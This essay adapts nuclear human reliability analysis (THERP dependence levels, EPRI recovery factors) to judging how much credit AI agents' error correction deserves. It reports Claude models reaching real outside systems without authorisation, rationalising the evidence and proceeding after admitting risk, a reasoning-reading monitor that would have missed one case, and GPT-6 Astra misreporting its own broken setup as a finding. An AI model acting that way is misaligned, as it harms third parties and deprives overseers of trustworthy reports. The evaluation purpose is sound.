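# Crediting error recovery when judging whether an AI agent is safe to deploy

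## What a recovery credit is and why it changes a safety judgement

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files, run commands or send messages. Agents make mistakes, but they sometimes notice and correct them before harm follows. A recovery credit is the amount by which an evaluator lowers the estimated probability of failure to account for that chance. It matters most when someone sets the agent's autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do without a person's approval. For half a century, analysts of nuclear plants have had to decide how much recovery to credit to human operators, and their field, human reliability analysis (HRA), has rules and numbers for doing so.

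A hypothetical customer service agent for an online shop edits customer records, issues refunds and sends emails. It makes an error in 1% of its actions, such as changing the address on the wrong account, refunding 500 dollars when the shop owed 50, or emailing the wrong person. At 10,000 actions a day, that is 100 errors a day. Whether the shop can accept this depends on how many of the errors go uncorrected long enough to harm someone. If the agent rereads a record after saving it, notices the wrong address and fixes it before the parcel ships, the error doesn't affect the customer.

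The arithmetic is one multiplication:

probability of an unrecovered error = probability of error × non-recovery probability

The non-recovery probability is the chance that an error, once made, is not corrected in time. HRA texts often call it a recovery factor, and it multiplies the error probability. If it is 0.1 for the shop's agent, the probability of an error that is not corrected in time is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, and ten of the day's hundred errors reach a customer. A factor of 1 means no credit for recovery.

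The multiplier should describe the errors this agent makes in use, which may be harder to catch than errors a tester plants. An agent that misread the refund policy may well misread it again while checking the refund, a problem known in HRA as dependence. The multiplier also varies with the kind of action. Suppose 30 of the 100 daily errors are emails sent to the wrong person, which can't be unsent, and the multiplier of 0.1 applies only to the other 70. Then 37 errors remain each day, instead of the 10 that would remain if 0.1 applied to all 100.

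### Human reliability analysis and THERP

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people fail at safety-critical tasks, such as opening the right valve during an emergency. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails a given task in a given situation. According to the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the best basis for an HEP is the number of errors of one type divided by the number of opportunities to make it. Such counts were rare, so most of the handbook's figures are extrapolations from related tasks or expert judgement, usually given with a range. An entry of 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) means a best guess of 1% and about a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside that range.

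Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), at a symposium in 1962. According to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012), Swain and colleagues spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons, before they applied the method to power plants. Boring credits THERP with introducing several features that later methods kept, including recovery. THERP breaks a job into steps and draws them as a tree, with a success branch and a failure branch at each step. A chance of recovery is a further branch that leads from a failure back to the success path. Boring puts typical HEPs for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the shop's agent, at 1%, errs about as often as a skilled person at the high end of that range.

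Nuclear regulators needed these numbers because they had changed how they judged plants. In the 1960s, US regulators judged a design by whether it would survive a fixed set of "credible" accidents. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes the concern that a chain of several ordinary failures might be more likely than the single failure the rules assumed. Probabilistic risk assessment, which regulators first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each accident sequence. Many sequences depend on what an operator does, so the calculation also needs probabilities for operators' actions. Swain and Guttmann cite the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island as evidence that people start accidents and make them worse, but also bring them under control. An analysis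 that counted operators' errors but left out their corrections would get their contribution wrong.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through a case in which a control-room crew responds to a small leak of reactor coolant. The crew must act when the water in a storage tank falls to six feet. The estimated chance that they omit this step is 0.0102, which already allows for one operator catching another's lapse. A low-level alarm provides another cue, which in human reliability analysis means a signal that can reveal an error. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are sounding at once and put the chance of missing this one at 0.05. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.0005 chance that the omission goes uncorrected, so the recovery credit for the alarm cuts the estimate by a factor of twenty. The estimated failure probability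 of the whole job falls only from 8.2% to 7.3%, because the alarm does not help with more likely errors elsewhere, such as misreading a graph, which has a 2.6% chance.

They also advise analysts to leave most recovery out of the first pass. Adding recovery can only lower an estimate, so if an accident sequence already looks unimportant without it, the analyst can stop there. Similarly, if an agent is safe enough with a recovery multiplier of 1, the analyst doesn't need to argue for recovery.

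Heo, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of Recovery Human Action Mechanisms in Nuclear Power Plants*, list the starting multipliers in a 1992 method, the Cause-Based Decision Tree: 0.1 for reviewing one's own work, and 0.5 or 0.1 for an extra crew member. The 0.1 in the shop example therefore matches a value used in nuclear analysis. Heo and colleagues object that a single number skips over the process of getting back to a safe state. Park, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Recovery Action Analysis Using the EMRALD Dynamic Risk Assessment Tool*, model that process for a worker who sets equipment wrongly out in the plant. The worker can fail at any of several steps: talking to the control room, going back to the equipment, and finding and correcting the fault. In their simulation, recovery failed in 8 of 1,543 opportunities, about 0.5%. That figure is only as reliable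 as the error rates and task times they fed in, and it is weak evidence of how often real crews recover. The simulation does show that a single multiplier can stand for several tasks in a row.

### Preventing, recovering, compensating, limiting

Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action that "exceeds some limit of acceptability". Calling an action an error doesn't imply blame or depend on what happens next. Spilling a cup of coffee is still an error if the coffee lands on the floor and misses the control panel, and they would treat it as a warning. Likewise, if the shop's agent sends an email to the wrong address and by chance nobody reads it, the agent has still made an error, and it gets no recovery credit because only luck prevented harm.

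Prevention and recovery are easy to confuse, but they enter the calculation at different points. Prevention lowers the probability of error by stopping the wrong action from happening. For example, the refund tool refuses any amount above the price of the order. Recovery lowers the non-recovery probability by correcting an error after it happens but before it causes harm. For example, the agent compares the refund with the order, sees the mismatch and cancels the payment before it settles.

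Compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without erasing it. If the agent charges a customer twice and the shop pays the money back a week later, the customer may still have paid an overdraft fee. A ceiling limits the size of an error. If each refund is capped at 100 dollars, the agent is just as likely to pay the wrong person and miss the mistake, but each mistaken refund is at most 100 dollars. Neither compensation nor a ceiling changes either probability in the formula, so both belong in a separate estimate of how much harm each surviving error does.

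Confusing prevention with recovery leads to double counting. If the refund tool's price check has already lowered the agent's measured error rate from 2% to 1%, an evaluator who also lists that check as a means of recovery credits it twice. The mistake is easy to make with nuclear safety terms, because Swain and Guttmann describe recovery factors as "preventive or compensatory". Anyone who borrows a nuclear figure should check whether it covers prevention, recovery or both.

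Recovery often works by restoration, which returns the affected state to what it was before the action, for example by putting the old address back in a customer's record. Restoration has to be applied to whatever the action changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have cleared the false belief from its memory but left the account renamed. Some effects can't be reversed or adequately compensated for, such as an email that reveals a customer's illness to a stranger, so safety depends almost entirely on preventing them.

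### Two opposite mistakes

An evaluator who ignores recovery can choose the less safe agent. A rival to the shop's agent might err in only 0.5% of its actions but seldom check them, so that its non-recovery probability is 0.8. It would then leave uncorrected errors in 0.4% of its actions, compared with 0.1% for the shop's agent. Someone who only counted errors would pick the rival, and uncorrected errors would affect customers four times as often. The shop's agent may also look worse in the logs because they show so many corrections.

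Real agents correct themselves often enough for this to matter. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene*, went through 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors. In 725 cases, just over half, the agent resolved the error without outside help, often within a few steps. On the desktop tasks three models differed a good deal:

| Model on desktop tasks | Errors per run | Share resolved | Unresolved errors per run |
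|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Another | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| A third | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |

The model that resolved the largest share of its errors still left more unresolved than another model, which had made fewer to begin with, so the formula needs both numbers. These shares are not yet recovery credits, because Duan and colleagues counted an error as recovered once the local problem had gone away within the run, which can happen after the damage is done. An agent that sent a wrong email and then a correct one could pass their test.

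The opposite mistake is to give too much credit for recovery. A third agent for the shop might err in 5% of its actions, while its developer claims a non-recovery probability of 0.01. By that claim, 0.05% of its actions would be uncorrected errors, half the first agent's rate. If the true probability is 0.5, the rate is 2.5%, fifty times the estimate. Any error in the non-recovery probability changes the estimate by the same factor, and the more mistakes an agent makes, the more the safety judgement depends on that probability.

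An agent can notice an error without recovering from it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. These figures don't give the probability that an agent fails to recover, because the sample excludes runs that a correction rescued. But an evaluator who gave credit whenever an agent noted in its log that something looked wrong would have credited recoveries that never happened in these runs.

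### How an agent differs from a plant operator

The most obvious difference is speed. In HRA, the time window is the time from the start of an event until corrective action no longer helps. Forester and colleagues note that most light-water reactors give operators minutes to hours. The shop's agent can send a batch of emails in seconds. It can also check its work in seconds, so it could still recover from its own error, but a colleague or supervisor would have too little time to look over the work.

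Agents also come in identical copies. Swain and Guttmann stress that every operator differs from all the others, and from himself from day to day. This makes people hard to predict, but it also means that one operator's blind spot need not be everyone's. If a shop runs 500 copies of one agent, all 500 may share a blind spot, and a confusing change to the returns policy could cause all of them to make errors in the same hour. The average of 0.1% would not reveal that risk. Copies do make measurement easier, because a tester can put the same model through the same task thousands of times. For human operators, Swain told Boring that the failure to gather more hard data on HEPs had been a disappointment.

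An evaluator needs a reason to apply a non-recovery probability measured on one version of an agent to the next version. The handbook figures that Bell and Swain use assume licensed staff with at least six months in their present jobs, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The differences between models in Duan and colleagues' counts suggest how far the recovery rate might change.

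HRA assumes that people mean to do the right thing and sometimes fail, an assumption that deserves more suspicion with agents than with plant staff. Swain and Guttmann exclude malevolent behaviour, so the formula doesn't cover it either. If an agent worked against its instructions and hid the traces, a non-recovery probability measured on its honest mistakes would not apply.

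## How much credit a check earns when it can fail for the same reason

Suppose the refund policy tells the shop's agent to refund the price of the item, and the agent takes this to mean the price of the whole order, both when it pays and when it checks the payment. The check might catch 99% of typing errors, but it would almost never catch this error, because the same misreading causes both the wrong payment and the failed check. Dependence is how much one failure raises the chance that the next check or action also fails.

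### THERP's five levels

Swain and Guttmann divided dependence into five levels and gave a formula for each. Let N be the probability that a check misses an error when the check is independent of the error's cause. Each formula converts N into the probability that the check misses, given that the error has happened. The table shows the results for a good check (N = 0.01) on an agent that errs in 1% of its actions.

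| Dependence | Probability that the check misses | With N = 0.01 | Actions with an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1% |

At 10,000 actions a day, the same check leaves one uncorrected error a day under zero dependence and about fifty under high dependence.

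Each formula is a weighted average of N and 1. Under high dependence the weights are equal, as if the check could not catch half of the errors and worked normally on the rest. Even a perfect check (N = 0) would then miss half of them, so it can at most halve the risk. The largest possible reduction is a factor of seven under moderate dependence and twenty under low dependence. Reducing N from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the share of errors left uncorrected tenfold if the check is independent, but by only 8% under high dependence, from 0.55 to 0.505. When dependence is high, an evaluator who wants to lower that share should focus on making the check more independent.

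Adding more checks of the same kind has a similar limit. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) points out that THERP's equations adjust each task only for the task immediately before it. For two highly dependent reviews in a row, the chance that both miss an error would therefore be calculated as about 0.505 × 0.505, or 0.26. But if both reviews miss the same half of the errors, the second adds almost nothing and the true chance stays near 0.5. An evaluator who lets one model review its work five times and multiplies five factors would be crediting the same check repeatedly.

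HRA analysts guard against this by setting a floor on combined probabilities, and He and colleagues list several such floors. Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to reconsider the assumed dependence if the joint failure probability is as low as 1 in a million when one person checks another, or 1 in 100,000 when one person does two related tasks. British practice sets the floor at 1 in 10,000 for a single operator and 1 in 100,000 for a team. If the shop multiplied its 1% error rate by a 0.01 chance of a miss for each of three supposedly independent reviews, it would get one uncorrected error in 100 million actions, or about one every 27 years. The floors come from work with people, so their values may not suit an agent, but an evaluator who gets a number that low should still look for a shared cause.

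The weights in the formulas have a weaker basis than their precise form suggests. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data came in. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park rewrite the five formulas as one:

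probability that the second action fails = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which THERP sets at 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Estimates of a from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, all above THERP's moderate level of about 14%.

These estimates can't yet replace the old weights. Each pair in the list had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and the value of N, 0.001, came from another HRA method. Having at least one joint failure in every pair rules out low estimates. For example, if five students fail the first action and one of them also fails the second, the estimate is 20%. The pairs were also successive operating steps rather than an error followed by a review of it. The study does give evaluators a way to estimate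 dependence from counts.

### What links a check to an error

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer guidance asks analysts to identify the link before they choose a number. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, distinguish three types of dependence. All three have counterparts in the shop:

- In cognitive dependence, both actions rely on the same information or the same understanding of the situation. The misread refund policy is an example.
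- In consequential dependence, the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. If the agent overwrites a customer's old address, the reviewer may have nothing left to compare the new one with.
- In resource-sharing dependence, both actions draw on something limited. An agent that has used up its allowance of tool calls on a muddled case may have none left for the check.

He and colleagues propose conditions under which an analyst may assume two actions are independent. The most useful conditions for checks are that a different crew performs the second action, that the second action has its own distinct cue, or that a long time has passed between the two. An analyst may also assume independence if a successful action comes in between, because it suggests that the operators have corrected their mistaken view.

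The International HRA Empirical Study, a simulator study reviewed by He and colleagues, suggests that new information can matter more than new people. Some crews facing a loss of cooling water failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators dried out. All of them then started it in time to prevent core damage. Most of the analysts who had used THERP-based dependence to predict the result expected more failures. The crews had gained time and extra cues, above all a flat water level reading that exposed a faulty instrument, and had fewer competing tasks. They were still the same people in the same room with the same procedures, all of which analysts usually treat as signs of strong dependence. He and colleagues caution that risk assessments don't normally analyse this kind of sequence. For agents, the result suggests that an evaluator should ask what information the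 reviewer has that the agent lacked when it made the mistake.

### Credit by type of error and by reviewer

The Cause-Based Decision Tree, a 1992 method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives different credit for different errors. *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) reproduces its table. The rows are eight ways an operator's thinking can go wrong. The columns are people who might notice, including the technical advisor, an engineer who watches the plant's key readings during an emergency, and the emergency centre, a support team outside the control room. A number is a fixed non-recovery probability, "none" means the analyst may not credit that reviewer, and "by time" means the credit depends on how much time remains.

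| Type of error | Self-review | Extra crew | Technical advisor | Next shift | Emergency centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not available | none | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lapse of attention | by time | none | by time | by time | by time |
| Data misread or passed on wrongly | none | none | by time | by time | by time |
| Misleading information | none | 0.5 | by time | by time | 0.1 |
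| Skipped step (most cases) | by time | 0.5 | none | by time | by time |
| Instruction misinterpreted | none | 0.5 | by time | by time | by time |
| Decision logic misinterpreted | none | 0.5 | by time | by time | by time |
| Deliberate violation | none | by time | by time | none | none |

Self-review earns credit for only two types of error, lapses of attention and skipped steps. In both cases the operator knew what to do but didn't do it, so a second look can help. An operator who misunderstood an instruction, or never had the information, will probably reach the same conclusion again. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose learns nothing by rereading it. Extra crew members earn credit for many of the errors that self-review can't catch, but the credit is usually only a multiplier of 0.5, which halves the estimate.

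Presley and colleagues add that self-review needs a second cue, such as an alarm or a later step in the procedure that prompts the operator to revisit the earlier decision. A general habit of being careful doesn't qualify. They also base each reviewer's credit on what that person can see. Staff in the emergency centre will not know that the control room skipped a step, but they will notice the water level falling in a steam generator.

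For the entries marked "by time", the analyst calculates the minutes left after the wait for the cue, the time to think and the time to act. EPRI's software then assigns a dependence level. The last column shows the result for self-review, which Heo and colleagues give a starting value of 0.1.

| Time left for recovery | Dependence | Non-recovery probability for N = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complete | 1 |
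| Under 15 minutes | High | 0.55 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Moderate | 0.23 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | Low | 0.15 |
| Over 60 minutes | Zero | 0.1 |

Suppose an operator has 60 minutes to prevent damage, a second alarm sounds after 20, and thinking and acting take another 15. That leaves 25 minutes, so dependence is moderate and the multiplier is 0.23. Heo and colleagues object that no technical evidence supports using the THERP equations to adjust recovery probabilities, so both the bands and the formulas are conventions.

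The rules, applied literally, would remove much of the credit the shop's agent received earlier. The agent checks its own work and has only seconds or minutes to correct it, so dependence would be high and its multiplier would rise from 0.1 to 0.55. The shop would then expect 55 uncorrected errors a day instead of ten. The table allows no self-review credit for a misread refund policy.

The division between slips and misunderstandings is plausible for agents, but the time bands are harder to transfer. Time helps a human crew because alarms sound, colleagues arrive and people calm down. A language model works from its context, the text that contains its instructions, tool outputs and earlier reasoning. If an hour passes and nothing new enters the context, the model has no new reason to change its conclusion. For an agent, it makes more sense to ask what new information the reviewer receives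 and how much of the agent's earlier reasoning is passed along with it.

### The same model in the same context

A check earns the least credit when an agent reviews its own work with everything it has already written still in view. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. Tsui planted a mistake either in the user's message or in text the model had supposedly written itself, keeping the question and the wording of the mistake the same, and let the model continue. If a model corrects the mistake when it comes from the user, it has the knowledge to correct it, so a failure to correct its "own" version must have another cause.

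Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user made the mistake, but in 28% when the mistake appears as its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its success rate. Across 14 open models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions containing real errors by language models.

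None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did slightly better on errors attributed to themselves. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical counts were 30 and 170. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

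An evaluator can't use 0.645 directly as the degree of dependence. Tsui warns that the figure comes from planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. It also compares two success rates, whereas a is a weight on the probability of failure. The evaluator can still use the findings that the same model can catch an error in one position and miss it in another, and that training and prompting change the size of the gap.

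Tsui also showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test alone doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it, but the shop's customer receives the wrong refund either way. If the shop's model behaved like these, showing the agent its uncorrected errors in a new message would have a non-recovery probability of about 0.9 or higher. That is worse than THERP's figure for a good check with high dependence. The tests covered mathematics and factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer gains little from a second look. An agent with tools can look things up, so it might do better.

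Newer models also make errors that they don't recognise as errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested several models on tasks that its own staff do. One of the two top scorers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It saw the missing answers, which were a sign of the error, but it had already settled on an explanation that assumed its setup was fine. Asking it to check its report for mistakes would probably not have helped unless someone also questioned the setup. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

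### The same model with a fresh context

A fresh copy is the same model started again without the earlier conversation. It has the same training, so it shares any gaps in the original's knowledge, but it has not spent hours committed to a plan.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic was most concerned about the run by Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly encountered signs that its environment was real and kept explaining them away.

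Anthropic later showed the tool outputs from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question. The model could recognise real evidence when shown it separately, but the context of the run led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

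The gap between 1% and 79% exaggerates the benefit of a fresh copy, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question unprompted. Another test partly addresses this problem. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model, with its full context, whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share was later between 5% and 25% for hundreds of actions, then fell almost to zero. Asking therefore helps, but less as the agent's own account of events builds up. The system condensed the context twice, and the share fell after the first time but rose to roughly 30% or 40% after the second. Anthropic advises caution about the exact percentages because it used language models to classify the answers.

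An agent will not undo an action it does not regard as an error. Mythos 5 said it believed the outside systems were simulated for an exercise, so by its own account it had nothing to recover from. EPRI's table does not let analysts credit self-review in cases of misleading information, and that row fits an agent wrongly told in its instructions that nothing is real. Anthropic was not sure that the model's stated belief was entirely sincere. If it was not, the closest row is deliberate violation, where self-review also gets no credit. The evaluator can therefore refuse the credit without determining what the model believed.

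The model often carried on even when it acknowledged the danger. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger signs that the target was real, the model raised that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it proceeded stayed at about 45%. In another test, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm. It stopped or reduced its actions in 7% of those cases and withdrew the admission in 56%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the live internet kept it from its original route in every replay, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of them. An evaluator should therefore credit a check for what the agent does after the warning.

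The timing of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

In EPRI's bands, more time for recovery means less dependence, but in this test a few more turns of the agent's own activity made the warning less effective. The measures differ, because EPRI counts the time left to correct an error and Anthropic counted turns since a reminder. Still, an evaluator who gives an agent more credit for having many steps left to notice an error could be moving the estimate in the wrong direction. There is better support for crediting a check immediately before the risky action.

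The other incidents show why one good outcome is not enough to earn credit. An internal research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model carried on in most of the other continuations, so the recovery may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the target was real would not have corrected that assumption, but clues that nobody had authorised the action made the model proceed much less often. Which cue helps depends on the mistake, as in EPRI's table.

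A separate reviewer can also pick up the agent's mistake by reading its explanation. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards read the model's written reasoning. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Tsui suggests passing one agent's output to another so that the error is no longer presented as the reviewer's own. That removes one source of dependence, but the monitor's failure suggests also withholding the agent's justification at first. For a refund, the fresh copy should see the order, the policy and the amount, and decide what the shop owes before it reads the agent's reasons.

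### A different model

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested an assumption developers often make, that a model from another company will make different mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

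When two models were both wrong on the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases in which both were wrong. Using a reviewer from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence, and choosing the most accurate one may lead to more shared errors.

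These percentages are not THERP's conditional miss probabilities. Suppose a reviewer answers the question independently and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the agent's. For this check:

probability of a miss = probability that the reviewer is also wrong × probability that both give the same wrong answer

Both probabilities on the right apply only to cases in which the agent is wrong. Kim and colleagues' 60% is an estimate of the last term. If the reviewer were also wrong in 40% of those cases, a made-up figure, the check would miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the errors, nearly double the 13% it would miss if wrong answers matched only by chance. An evaluator would have to measure the reviewer's actual error rate in those cases on the agent's own task. Real tasks offer many more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice question, so two models are less likely to match by accident, but a confusing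 policy could still lead both to the same misreading.

Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they shared the mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. An evaluator who uses one model to count another's uncorrected errors will likewise miss the errors that both models share.

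Models may also favour their own work for reasons other than shared mistakes. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models are no less biased towards their own output and can be more biased. The shop's agent, asked to choose between its own draft and a colleague's correction, may keep the draft even when the correction is better. The finding doesn't give a multiplier, because it concerns preference between two pieces of work rather than a miss rate. It is still a good reason not to let the model that made an error decide whether to accept the correction.

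### Tests and people

A deterministic test is an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input. The shop could run one after each refund to compare the amount with the item's price, and cancel the payment if the two differ. The test doesn't interpret the refund policy, so it can't misread the policy as the agent did. In HRA terms, the test supplies a distinct cue, which is one of He and colleagues' grounds for assuming independence.

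The test is no longer independent if the agent controls what it checks. If the agent wrote the test after misreading the policy, the test would enforce the wrong rule every time. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order and passed that order to the test, the amount would match and the refund would go through. The shop should therefore have someone else write the test, and the test should take the order number directly from the customer's request.

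A test also covers only the errors that someone anticipated. Suppose the refund test catches every wrong amount but no wrong recipients, and 60% of the agent's refund errors are wrong amounts and 40% are wrong recipients. The non-recovery probability is 0 for wrong amounts and 1 for wrong recipients, so the average is 0.4. That average would mislead the shop if the mix of errors changed, so keeping the two figures separate is safer. Bell and Swain's low-level alarm had the same limit, since it reminded operators of the step they had omitted but did nothing about a misread graph.

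A person who reviews the agent's work has different training and, ideally, different information. HRA would treat the reviewer as a different crew member, but EPRI's usual factor of 0.5 for extra crew suggests that we shouldn't assume the reviewer is independent. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary, "refunded the order price according to policy", has the same misleading information as the agent. Opening the order and the policy gives the supervisor a cue that doesn't come from the agent. The nuclear figures assume trained staff who share a control room, so they don't show how well a shop supervisor would catch errors after reading two hundred refunds in an afternoon.

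### Which levels have data behind them

None of the experiments on language models directly measured any of THERP's levels. An evaluator can still use the results to choose cautious starting values, and to see which of those values rest on evidence about models and which rest on an analogy with nuclear crews.

| Reviewer | Cautious starting level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | Complete for misunderstandings, high for slips | Tsui's and Anthropic's data support strong dependence; the split by type of error is an analogy with EPRI's table |
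| Fresh copy that reads the agent's reasoning | Complete for misunderstandings, high for slips | One missed incident in Anthropic's tests; otherwise analogy |
| Fresh copy that sees only the evidence | High | Data disagree: a large gain in Anthropic's test, very little in Tsui's |
| Different model | High until tested on the task | Kim and colleagues' data argue against zero dependence but do not identify a level |
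| Deterministic test written by someone else | Zero for errors it covers, complete for the rest | Analogy with distinct cues |
| Person who sees the original records | High | Analogy with EPRI's 0.5 for extra crew |

The entry for a fresh copy is the least settled. In Anthropic's test, the model had the knowledge to recognise the evidence, but its context interfered. In Tsui's test, many of the errors may have been beyond the models' knowledge, which a new context doesn't supply. A team that wants to credit a fresh copy needs to know whether its own agent's errors come from context or from missing knowledge.

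It can find out by counting. Suppose the shop collects 200 errors that its agent really made and gives each case to a fresh copy, which misses 110. The non-recovery probability for that check is 110/200, or 0.55, provided that the agent corrects every error that the copy reports and does so in time. No dependence formula is needed, because the count already includes every shared cause. If the copy misses only 10% of comparable errors by people, the shop can take 0.1 as a rough value of N and use Yang and Park's formula to find the dependence:

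a = (0.55 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.5

That is THERP's high level of dependence. The shop can also use it to decide where to focus its effort, since better instructions for the reviewer might reduce the 10% but would not affect the other half of the errors.

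## Where recovery credits misled human reliability analysts

Nuclear analysts seldom have 200 real errors to count, so they have based most recovery credits on judgement. That judgement has gone wrong in several ways, and the field has tried to correct each one. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers could watch thousands of checks.

### Different analysts, different credit

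EPRI's table listed a credit for each type of error and reviewer, but analysts applied it inconsistently. Presley and colleagues reported that estimates for similar actions at different plants could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on the analyst. They blamed the 1992 guidance behind the table, which explained the credits in general paragraphs without worked examples. It limited credit to factors that were certain to operate, but did not list those factors or explain how to choose a level of dependence.

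In a hypothetical case, two analysts study the same plant and start with the same 1% chance that misleading instruments cause a crew to fail. One decides that nobody would notice in time and leaves the estimate at 1%. The other gives recovery credit for the technical advisor and the emergency centre, multiplying the estimate by 0.1 for each, and arrives at 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower.

EPRI responded with five decision trees, one for each kind of reviewer. In each tree, the analyst answers a fixed series of questions to reach either a level of dependence or no credit.

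| Reviewer | What the analyst must establish |
|---|---|
| Next shift | The time window is longer than a shift, and the handover comes after the cue but early enough to act |
| Emergency centre | The emergency plan requires the centre to open, and it opens early enough to help |
| Technical advisor | The advisor has reached the control room and monitors a reading that would reveal the problem |
| Extra crew | People beyond the minimum crew are available, for example from a second reactor that shares the control room |
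| Self-review | A second alarm or a later step in the procedure sends the operator back to the decision |

Answering the timing questions can remove much of the recovery credit. Suppose a crew has 90 minutes to prevent damage, the emergency centre takes 60 minutes to open, and thinking and acting take another 20. That leaves ten minutes for recovery, so dependence is high and a nominal multiplier of 0.1 becomes 0.55. An analyst who looked only at the 90-minute window might have assumed independence and kept the 0.1.

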